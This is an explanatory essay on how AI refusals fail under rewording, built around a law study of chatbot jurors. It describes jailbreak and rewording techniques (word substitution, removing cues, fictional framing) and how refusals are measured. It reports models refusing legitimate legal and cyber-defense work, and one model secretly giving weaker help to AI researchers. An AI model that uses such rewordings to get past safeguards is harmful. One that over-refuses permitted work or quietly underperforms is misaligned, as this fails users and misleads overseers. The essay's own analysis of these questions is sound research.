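# The Brittleness of AI Model Refusals to Rewording

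## What makes an AI system refuse, and how refusals are measured

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude refuse some requests. A refusal is a reply that declines to do all or part of what the user asked. It is one kind of guardrail, which is any measure meant to stop a deployed AI system from giving harmful help. A system that refuses a request will often answer it once the user replaces a word, leaves out some context or sets the request in a story. Researchers call a deliberate attempt to get past a guardrail an attack, or a jailbreak. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an overview by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists jailbreaks among the weaknesses that developers acknowledge in their own documentation.

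How serious the weakness is depends partly on where a refusal came from and partly on how testers count.

### Learning to refuse

Developers first train a language model, the program behind a chatbot, to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The model learns a great deal about language and the world this way, but the training doesn't reward it for declining requests. At this stage, it continues a harmful question as it would a harmless one, with text that is likely to follow.

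The refusals come from further training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made its InstructGPT models from GPT-3, an existing text predictor. People wrote examples of good replies, and the developers trained the model to imitate them. People then compared the model's replies, and the developers used those preferences to create a reward, a score that the model is trained to increase. The same method can teach a model to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training, if the examples pair those requests with a polite refusal and the ratings favor that refusal.

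*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent training method from OpenAI. The developers give a reasoning model a prompt on a sensitive subject, along with the company's written policy on that subject, and have it work out a reply. Another model filters out the unsafe replies. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train a new model on them and the remaining replies, so that it learns to follow the policy without being shown it. In a second stage, the new model writes its own replies and other models score them.

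OpenAI scored its earlier models on whether they correctly refused. Yuan and colleagues call the result brittle because it depends heavily on the intent that the prompt implies. In their example, one of these models, o3, fully answered a technical question when it was worded neutrally but refused outright when the wording hinted at a harmful purpose, though both versions asked for the same information.

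For GPT-5 they changed the score to

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both parts running from 0 to 1. To take some invented values, a very helpful but clearly dangerous reply (0.9 × 0) earns nothing, a safe but curt refusal (0.1 × 1) earns 0.1, and a general reply that leaves out the dangerous detail (0.6 × 1) earns 0.6. Training therefore favors partial help over a flat no. In a controlled comparison the new method made a model safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. It also makes refusals harder to count, since a reply can now decline half a request and fulfill the rest.

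### One request, several guardrails

A chatbot's refusals can come from more than one mechanism. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates defenses that change the model from defenses that a company adds around it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual outer arrangement as one filter for incoming prompts and another for outgoing replies. Each filter is a classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or replies and flags or blocks some of them.

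Suppose a law researcher asks a chatbot to play a juror in an invented burglary trial and vote guilty or not guilty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a set of safeguards in enough detail to trace most of this harmless request's path through them.

A user's request usually reaches the model along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company or an app's developer writes and the user normally never sees. These instructions can change which requests the model refuses. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. A month earlier, Anthropic had largely addressed some weaknesses in Claude Fable 5 on self-harm and child safety by updating the system prompt. The same model may therefore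 refuse the juror request in one product and comply with it in another.

A fast classifier then sorts messages by topic. In GPT-5.6 it flags messages about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, so a message about a burglary trial should pass. A flagged conversation would go to a slower model, which compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

The model then reads the system prompt and the request, and writes either a verdict or a refusal. Refusal training takes effect at this step. The classifiers screen for other subjects, so when a juror request is refused, the refusal most likely comes from the model itself.

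In the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system stops showing the reply to the user until a separate check decides whether to block it.

Finally, the same request can succeed or fail depending on the account that sends it. OpenAI reviews accounts whose traffic crosses certain risk thresholds, and can apply stricter blocking, suspend the accounts or ban them. Vetted researchers can apply for looser limits. With Astra, a newer model, the account also affects what the model itself refuses. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that look risky get a model that declines a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

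### Which part refused?

The researcher whose juror request fails sees a sentence or two of apology and often cannot tell what produced it. Software developers get more information. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes a classifier's block, which carries a machine-readable label, from a refusal by Claude itself, which arrives as ordinary text. The label usually names a policy area, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless work can trigger the classifiers too. The signals have also varied. In a guide from June 2026, Anthropic wrote that both kinds of refusal came back under the same label.

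Users of the Claude apps may not see a refusal when a classifier blocks a request to one of the Fable models, because the app often passes the request to a less capable Claude model and shows a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the text that triggers a block may not be the user's own. For a while, one safeguard made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker help with building advanced language models without telling the user, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible.

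Researchers who run the whole system themselves can tell which part of it produced each refusal. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a text classifier in front of two openly available models and sent 100 harmful prompts in each condition. When the classifier blocked a prompt, a fixed sentence replaced the model's reply, so they could count the classifier's refusals exactly. The classifier produced none of the refusals when the harmful text was inside an image, which it could not read. It produced 41 to 45% when it read disguised requests as an attacker would send them, and 99% when the testers gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no real classifier would have. All three systems would have had the same description in a results table.

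A blocked attempt also doesn't show what the model could have done. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a puzzle-based test, a content filter stopped 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through.

### Two fractions

The refusal rate is the number of requests refused divided by the number asked. On harmful requests a high rate is good. On harmless ones it measures over-refusal, the refusing of requests that deserve an answer. The attack success rate is the number of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer, divided by the number tested. The two need not add up to 100%, as a made-up test of 50 harmful requests shows:

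| Outcome (invented numbers) | Original wording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 45 | 20 |
| Reply with nothing usable in it | 3 | 18 |
| Harmful answer | 2 | 12 |

Rewording cuts the refusal rate from 90% (45/50) to 40% (20/50). The attack success rate after rewording is 24% (12/50). A tester who counted every non-refusal as a success would report 60% (30/50) from the same replies.

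A refusal rate on the original wording does not show how often the model refuses other wordings. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of refusals on political subjects, points out that a model can be strict when first asked and still be easy to get around. Some developers therefore report refusal rates on prompts that already contain an attack. OpenAI reports 91.5% for Astra on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and presents this as progress in the model itself. It likewise ran its jailbreak tests for GPT-5.6 without the full set of safeguards outside the model, so such figures do not describe what a customer would encounter.

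Testers also have to decide what to do when another model answers in place of the one being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, says this complicated outside tests of Fable 5 and that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that counted every refusal as a failure and one that included the substitute model's answers.

Most of the harmful requests come from shared lists. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has 520 harmful instructions. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which involve images. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), introduced StrongREJECT, which combines a method for scoring replies with 313 forbidden prompts whose answers a person can check. AdvBench is the weakest of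 the three. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its prompts asked for instructions for a bomb, so a single gap in a model's training could count many times.

### Judging the answers

Early tests often searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted an attack as successful if none appeared. This takes little computation but can be very inaccurate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. Translating the requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase search, but 2.7% according to an AI judge. When the researchers read one model's 50 replies, they found that in 31 it had neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

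An AI judge is a language model that receives the request, the reply and a set of scoring instructions. The StrongREJECT judge decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0. So does a reply that refuses nothing but gets the lowest mark on both ratings. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75.

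Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with the median rating of five human labelers on 1,361 replies. On average, the phrase search overstated harm by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the StrongREJECT judge overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank the attack methods in the wrong order. They found that this was partly because many attacks make the model less capable as well as more willing. Not every attack on newer models reduces capability much. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best general-purpose jailbreak that OpenAI found, compared with 83.6% without it.

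AI judges also make mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues propose testing them first on difficult cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies, and found that many earlier judges did poorly. Which scoring method is stricter can also depend on the attack. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that wraps requests in science fiction scored 0% with a specially trained classifier and 37.3% with the AI judge, but the classifier gave the translated requests a much higher score than the judge did. Without human labels for the individual replies, nobody can tell which was wrong.

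The number of tries also matters. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1% and 90 tries, that is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an old and small model, the 50 requests in their original wording. With one try per request, the AI judge found no harmful answers. With 100 tries per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. A request that fails once and succeeds after rewording might therefore have succeeded if repeated unchanged, so a fair test of rewording has to give the original wording as many tries as the new wording.

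## The juror study and the argument drawn from it

American judges often have to guess how a reasonable juror would take a piece of evidence. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) tested whether chatbots could stand in for the jurors. Sean Harrington is director of technology and innovation at the University of Oklahoma's law school, and Hayley Stillwell is an associate professor there. Refusals hindered the study early on. The 57-page law review article spends about a page on them, including a short argument that such refusals protect little.

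The study's test case comes from a line of US Supreme Court decisions about joint trials. George and William stand trial together for armed robbery, and the jury hears what George told the police. In one version of the statement, he names William as his partner. In another he says "the other person", and in a third a blank replaces the name. In the fourth, George only describes a conversation with someone called John on the drive to the robbery, but William later testifies that he knew the two were talking, which puts him in the car. The juror rates from 0 to 10 how much the statement raises the likelihood of finding William guilty.

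In spring and early summer 2025, Harrington and Stillwell gave this task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5. For each version, each model had to invent twenty jurors with the mix of backgrounds that a federal jury pool would have, then give each juror's rating and a brief reason for it. At this stage, the researchers only wanted to see whether the models could do the task. Some of the jurors were odd, including a 102-year-old marine biologist who also worked as a DJ, and Michael Scott, the office manager from the television comedy *The Office*.

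### The refusals and the rewordings

In dozens of early runs, mainly in April and early May, the models often declined the juror task because they treated it as a possible request for legal advice. Claude refused most of the time, even when the prompt explained that the work was academic research. Gemini refused less often, but its refusals were harder to interpret because it tended to return blank replies or vague disclaimers about misuse. GPT-4o seldom refused, though it sometimes hedged or added warnings. Its result comes from June, however, so the later date or a better prompt may explain part of the difference.

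Harrington and Stillwell find the caution understandable. Some jurisdictions define the unauthorized practice of law broadly, and even a pretend opinion on a defendant's guilt could conceivably interest a regulator. But they call the refusals brittle. Three kinds of change got them past most of the refusals: replacing "juror" with "participant", removing legal cues, and presenting the task as fiction. The article does not include the reworded prompts, so the examples below are invented to show what each change does to a request like theirs.

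| Change | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| None | You are a juror in William's robbery trial. From 0 to 10, how much more likely does George's statement make you to find William guilty? |
| Word substitution | You are a participant in William's robbery trial. From 0 to 10, how much more likely does George's statement make you to find William guilty? |
| Cue removal | George says that he and another person committed a robbery. From 0 to 10, how much more likely does this make it that William was the other person? |
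| Fictional frame | In a short story, Ana is a juror in William's robbery trial. From 0 to 10, how much more likely does George's statement make her to find William guilty? |

The study then tested the accuracy of newer models. About 1,200 US adults eligible for jury service each rated one version of George's statement, and the models predicted each person's rating from that person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 missed by 2.52, 2.93 and 3.36 points on average, while people's ratings differed from their group's average by 2.03. Claude's predictions were 2.34 points too low on average and Gemini's were 0.81 too high, while GPT-4.1's showed almost no bias in either direction.

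### The argument, step by step

Harrington and Stillwell draw their conclusion about refusals in a few sentences and leave some of the reasoning unstated. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. Modest rewording turns a refusal into compliance.
2. The reworded request asks for the same thing as the original.
3. So the refusal tracks the wording of a request and not what it asks for.
4. So the guardrail is superficial.
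5. So it slows novices but does little to stop determined actors.

Step 2 needs checking even for a harmless task. In the table, the fictional wording keeps the request for the same number as the original, but the wording without legal cues changes the question slightly, from how far a juror would move toward a guilty verdict to whether William did it. A guilty verdict requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the difference matters for research on juries because the Supreme Court cases depend on what jurors do with such a statement in a courtroom. Even the one-word change makes the request ambiguous, since a "participant" in a trial could be a witness. Harrington and Stillwell may well have written better versions, but without the text nobody can compare them with the originals.

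Step 3 overlooks the possibility that wording is also evidence of purpose. OpenAI's o3 refused a question only when the phrasing hinted at harm. A model that does this is responding to a guess about the user, which may be a bad one. Harrington and Stillwell write about bypassing filters, but that word fits only if the models were right to refuse, and the juror task was legitimate academic research.

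"Superficial", in step 4, could mean that a refusal responds to surface features of the text, or just that it takes little effort to defeat. The article doesn't specify which. In support, it cites *PrisonBreak* (2024), by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, which describes an attack that flips fewer than 25 of the bits (zeros and ones) that store a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone typing prompts into a chatbot can't do that. The attack may show that refusals are easy to damage by changing the model's weights, but it isn't evidence about how they respond to rewording.

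It is also unclear which guardrail the argument is about. The article uses "filters" and "guardrails" almost interchangeably, and a blank reply from Gemini could come from a separate classifier or a technical fault. GPT-4.1 also refused at times, and Harrington and Stillwell suspect its training was the cause, because a leaked copy of its system prompt contains no instruction to avoid legal advice. Their guess is reasonable, but the leaked prompt is from ChatGPT's iPhone app, and requests sent through the API don't necessarily include it. The only refusal the article prints dates from 2024 and doesn't help much. In it, Gemini declines to explain why an app for simulating jurors is broken, on the grounds that it is only a language model.

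Step 5 has the least support. The article's "novice users" are presumably people with little skill in prompting AI, and a determined actor is anyone who keeps trying after a refusal. Harrington and Stillwell tested neither group, so evidence on who gives up has to come from other studies. They reworded the prompts themselves, and they were determined and had a good deal of technical help. The last step is also in tension with the first, because if replacing one word is enough to get past a refusal, a novice could do it by accident. The smaller the rewording needed, the weaker the case that refusals slow novices down.

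The original conclusion is also only that determined actors can get a model to produce simulated legal reasoning. Extending the argument to dangerous requests requires the further assumption that models refuse those in the same way and no more firmly.

### The missing counts

The article gives no refusal counts before or after rewording. It says that Claude refused "most of the time" and that the changes worked on "most filters". It doesn't say which change worked on which model, whether one change alone was enough, or how many tries each wording got. Three models, four versions of George's statement and four wordings (the original and three changes) make 48 combinations, so a few dozen runs would be about one try for each.

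When each wording is tried only once, luck alone can make rewording look effective. Suppose a model refuses the juror request 70% of the time, whatever the wording. A researcher tries the original once, gets a refusal, and then tries three rewordings once each. The chance that at least one rewording gets an answer is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If that happened, the researcher would believe that rewording works, even though it made no difference.

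Refusals can vary by chance even when the prompt stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, running each prompt 20 times. The runs differed only in their random starting points and in temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. A judge model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, 5 to 12% of the prompts got more than one label across five runs, though Larsen attributes some of that to inconsistency in the judge.

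The variation was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. He found that 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. He thinks this is because training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while the line on copyright is blurry. A request to play a juror is probably more like the copyright requests, since it resembles legal advice without being legal advice. Chance may therefore explain some of what Harrington and Stillwell saw. The juror task is also a doubtful guide to how a model handles subjects on which its training is clear.

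Chance probably doesn't fully explain the change. It would be a poor explanation if Claude went from refusing most of the time to complying most of the time, and the article reads as though something like that happened. But readers have to take the size of the change on trust.

### Retired models and newer ones

Repeating the study would settle some of this, but Harrington and Stillwell warn that the versions they used are no longer accessible through standard interfaces. That is true of two of the three. Google shut down the Gemini 1.5 models on September 29, 2025. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists October 28, 2025 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the company's own platforms, and acknowledges that researchers lose the use of old models for comparison when they are retired. GPT-4o is a partial exception, because although it left ChatGPT in February 2026, as OpenAI (2026)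 announced, OpenAI is keeping two dated versions available to software developers until January 14, 2027. But GPT-4o seldom refused in the study, so it offers the least to test.

The models were also not quite the most advanced public versions at the time, although the article describes them that way. Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, before the April runs.

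Newer models seem to refuse the juror task less often, and some of the evidence comes from the same article. The only prompt it prints has blanks for a juror's sex, ethnicity and so on, so it must belong to the accuracy test rather than the runs in which models invented their own jurors. This prompt keeps all the legal cues. It calls the model a "Federal Jury Simulator", describes the trial, and asks how much the evidence raises the likelihood of finding William guilty. The statistics cover 1,198 people for each of the three models, so all three eventually produced a full set of ratings even though the prompt openly mentioned a jury. GPT-4.1 still refused occasionally, citing legal advice. The prompt also describes the simulator as a behavioral-science engine, and Harrington and Stillwell say they chose the role partly to avoid moralizing answers, so the framing may partly explain why the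 models complied.

Other researchers have since openly used chatbots as jurors. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated together over a robbery charge and unanimously acquitted the defendant. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 newer models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. The system prompt gave the model a juror's background and political leanings, and the user prompt asked for a verdict, either not guilty or guilty of a listed charge. The models, including three versions of Claude, returned 432,000 decisions.

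That total doesn't rule out refusals. Wu describes 960 decisions per case, which would make 480,000 over 500 cases. Still, the models gave hundreds of thousands of verdicts when prompts openly mentioned the trial, a task that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had mostly refused in the spring of 2025.

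## When a rewording evades a rule and when it corrects a mistake

The argument from the juror study assumes that a reworded request is still the same request. If it is, and the model was right to refuse the original, the rewording bypasses the guardrail. If the model should have answered the original, the rewording only corrects a mistake. If the two wordings are different requests, the model may have been right to refuse one and answer the other.

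### Two meanings of "the same request"

One way to decide is to apply what could be called the effects standard, under which two requests are the same if a full answer to either would let a person do the same things. Replacing "juror" with "participant" in the juror request meets this standard if the model still takes "participant" to mean a juror, because the researcher gets the same rating and can use it in the same study.

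The evidence standard is to compare what the two wordings reveal about the asker's purpose. Suppose one user wants the juror's rating for a law review article, and another writes that he wants it to decide which of the real jurors to threaten. The rating would be the same in both cases, but most people would help only the first user, because the second has revealed that he plans to threaten a juror.

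The standards can also conflict in the opposite direction. If a user asks for a general explanation of something dangerous and then for exact quantities, she may have revealed nothing new about her purpose, but an answer with quantities would let her do much more.

The third step of the argument, that a refusal depends on how a request is worded and not on what is requested, assumes the effects standard. Under the evidence standard, a model that changes its answer when the stated purpose changes may be doing what its developer wants.

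### How OpenAI treats purpose and context

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, uses both standards. For illicit activities in general, the user's stated purpose matters. A model should refuse a user who reveals an illegal plan, even if it would give the same facts to someone else, because OpenAI regards helping as endorsing the plan.

In one pair of examples, a user who wants to build a spherical bomb asks for its volume to be sure of getting enough explosives, and the model should refuse. Another user just asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, and the model should calculate it (4π/3, or about 4.2 cubic meters). In the first case, OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the model declines to help with the bomb but then gives the volume of a plain sphere. The formula is in any geometry textbook, so refusing can't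 do much to stop a bomb-maker and just keeps the model from taking part in the plan.

For the most dangerous information, OpenAI's rules follow the effects standard alone. OpenAI forbids detailed, usable steps for making weapons or illegal drugs in any context, even for a good cause. It also treats disguised content, such as text in code or in another language, as equivalent to the plain version.

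When the purpose of a request is unclear, as it often is, the model should assume good intentions and comply unless another rule forbids the answer. It should never ask about the user's intent to decide whether to comply. The model will list shoplifting methods for a shopkeeper who asks what to look out for but refuse someone who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, so a thief could get the list by posing as a shopkeeper. OpenAI concedes that this is "not ideal" but thinks it would be impractical to withhold everything that might have a bad use. It regards the thief's deception as misuse by a person, not misbehavior by the model, and may act against the account.

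These rules describe intended behavior, which models don't always match. They seem to be current, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention intent among the changes in the August 2026 update. They conflict slightly with the criticism by Yuan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, that o3 was brittle because it depended so heavily on implied intent. The two positions are compatible if a plain statement of a bad purpose should change the answer and a vague hint of one shouldn't. But a tester who counts every changed answer as a failure will include some cases where the model followed the rules.

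### Four rewordings

The juror task is the easiest case. The ratings enable nothing harmful, and Harrington and Stillwell wanted them for academic research. By either standard, the models had no good reason to refuse, so the rewording corrected a mistake.

Rewordings that add a credible professional reason to a sensitive question are harder to classify. For example, someone asking about shoplifting might add that they own a shop. If that is true, the model has relevant new information and its answer corrects a mistake, but if it is false, the rewording has evaded the rule. The wording is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from the text which has happened. A more credible reason doesn't help much, since a liar can supply convincing details.

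A developer can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing an answer that would be acceptable even if the user's claim were false. The shopkeeper's list, as OpenAI describes it, names common methods but leaves out detailed instructions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user gives his age and family situation and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer general arguments instead of tailored persuasion, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. Where the rules forbid an answer in every context, a professional reason makes no difference, so a model would break the rule by giving a forbidden recipe even to an honest chemist.

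In the third case, the rewording removes a statement of bad intent. Someone asks for the volume of the bomb he is building, gets a refusal, and asks again in a new conversation without mentioning his plan. His purpose hasn't changed, and the answer would enable the same things. For him this is a bypass, because the guardrail was meant to deny help to a person with that plan and he got the help anyway. The model, however, has followed its rules, because the new conversation contains nothing to refuse. If he had asked again in the same conversation, answering would have been harder to justify, because OpenAI wants its models to take context and any available user history into account.

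A tester who has both wordings will record a successful attack. That fairly describes what the person achieved, but it isn't evidence that the model misread anything. It does show the limits of a rule that depends on users announcing their plans. How much this matters depends on the information requested. It hardly matters for the volume of a sphere, and for a weapon recipe, the rules on content should lead to a refusal whether or not the user mentions a plan.

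When a request is reworded as fiction, whether it evades the rule depends on what the reply contains. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a character makes an illegal drug. The scene can convey the fumes and the fear of discovery without a usable recipe, and a model that refused to write it would be over-refusing. If the scene includes the correct quantities, temperatures and times, a reader could use it to make the drug, and the reply is a bypass even if the novelist is sincere. Evaluators can therefore judge this case from the text of the reply, though they may need an expert to tell whether the details would work.

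### How often models refuse legitimate requests

The more often models refuse safe requests, the more likely it is that a successful rewording corrects a mistake rather than evades a rule. XSTest, an early test of such over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that share words with unsafe ones, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. A later test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't.

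Newer models do well on tests of this kind. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, including 5,914 harmless ones, and found the classic over-refusal tests "close to saturated", meaning scores have little room to improve. Models can still refuse harmless requests in real work, partly because it contains more sensitive material than a question about Harry Potter.

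*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in an approved contest, so the researchers could treat every refusal as a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rate also varied by task, from zero for reading logs to 43.8% for making systems harder to attack. The researchers identified refusals by searching the replies for set patterns and counted vague or evasive help as refusal, so a count of outright refusals would be lower.

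The models refused more often when students mentioned that they had permission. For example, the models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rephrased refused prompts to remove these mentions, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, though luck may explain some of the fall. The models also refused 50% of prompts that had both a claim of permission and words associated with attacks, but this figure deserves little weight because the paper's other percentages imply that only about ten prompts had both.

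Lawyers can run into the same problem. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models of the kind a court might run on its own computers to keep case files private. They took 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts on subjects such as violence and illegal activity, and began each with a sentence introducing the user as a defense lawyer or as legal counsel at a national supreme court. The researchers report that refusals rose significantly in three of the models, by 2 to 20 times. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without the introduction and not many more with it. Two of the models refused more often after a polite professional introduction than after a sentence saying the usual restrictions didn't apply.

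The researchers then asked the models for the key information in 1,652 passages from real Swiss criminal judgments. On the English versions, Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% without the supreme-court introduction and 69.0% with it. Gemma 4, which had reacted to the introduction on the OR-Bench prompts, refused almost none of the passages either way. The size of the effect depends on the model and the text. The models ran without any outside classifier, so the refusals must have come from the models themselves.

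In these two studies, giving a professional reason that was true, or at least harmless, tended to make refusals more likely. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often invent them. Whatever the cause, an honest user can sometimes get better help by leaving out true information about who they are. Such a rewording corrects a mistake, even though a dishonest user could make the same kind of change for a bad reason.

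Such refusals hindered the investigation of a real attack in July 2026. An autonomous AI system had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company's staff wanted AI to help reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. In a later report, the company named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

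Hugging Face complains that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". In this case the text offered little basis for telling them apart, because the responders had to submit the attacker's own commands. Rewording wouldn't have helped much either, since they needed to analyze those commands. In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't report how many requests were blocked or whether a classifier or the model itself blocked them. Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that refusals like these give attackers the advantage. Hugging Face more cautiously recommends that defenders have a model of their own ready before an attack, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

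In all of these examples, the request itself was legitimate. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examined requests that do involve breaking a rule, but one that may not deserve obedience. A tenant might want to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families, or an employee might want to avoid a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. The researchers had an AI model write 1,290 requests, including a control group with fair rules, and sent them to 18 configurations of recent models.

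The models didn't provide the requested help in 75.4% of the cases where the rule was unfair or had some other serious defect. Some of those requests also called for dangerous knowledge, which gave the models a separate reason to refuse, but the figure was still 59.6% without them. Both figures include replies that offered sympathy or pointed to a legal remedy without doing what the user asked. Some users might be happy with a legal remedy, so the 75.4% figure probably overstates how often the models were useless. According to an AI judge, the models discussed whether the rule was defective in 57.5% of these cases, which would mean they often recognized the problem and declined anyway. But the judge tended to report such discussion where human reviewers found none, so the true share is probably lower.

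Neither standard of sameness can settle these cases. If the tenant gets help only after rewording the request, we may know what the answer enables and why the tenant wants it. But whether the rewording evaded a rule or corrected a mistake still depends on whether the housing policy deserves enforcement, and people will sometimes disagree about that.

### Why fewer bypasses can mean more over-refusals

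Making models more willing to help isn't enough to solve the problem, because a more permissive model may be no better at telling defective rules from fair ones. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about defective rules, compared with 7.7 to 10.8% for the GPT-5.4 models. But Pattison and colleagues found that it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair rules, compared with an average of 4.2% for all the models. Grok-4 was less than twice as likely to help when the rule was defective as when it was fair, while the models as a group were about six times as likely.

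In a simplified model of the trade-off, a system scores every request for how harmful it looks and refuses any request that scores above a cutoff. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and those of harmful requests follow one with an average of 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap.

| Cutoff (invented example) | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
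|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |

Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to make the system better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If harmful requests scored 3 on average, a system with a cutoff of 1 would still refuse 16% of the harmless requests but would answer only 2% of the harmful ones.

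Rewording, by contrast, can lower the score of a harmful request without changing what the answer enables. If attackers learned to lower their requests' average score from 2 to 1, a cutoff of 1 would let half of them through. To bring that share back to 16%, the developer would have to move the cutoff to 0 and refuse half of all harmless requests. When new wording easily gets harmful requests past a model, its developer is therefore under pressure to make it refuse more legitimate users.

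There is good evidence that real models face something like this trade-off. Pattison and colleagues report that OR-Bench's comparison of 32 models found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by safety and by over-refusal gave the same order. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same problem within a single model. Training that strengthens refusals of harmful prompts can also make the model refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

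The trade-off is unavoidable only while the system's ability to tell requests apart stays fixed, and even then developers can set different cutoffs for different topics. They can be lenient about simulated jurors, where a wrong answer does little damage, and strict about weapons. Partial answers also help, because the system can give a shopkeeper a useful list of things to watch for without deciding whether the shop exists. But when two people send the same words and need different answers, the system can't tell them apart from the text alone and needs other information.

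## Replacing or removing the words that signal harm

A system that judges requests by their text has to rely partly on individual words, which users can change. They can replace a word that triggers a refusal with a neutral one, or remove it along with the context it carried. Harrington and Stillwell did both to the juror request. The difference matters for their argument because a good substitution keeps the request the same, while a removal may change it.

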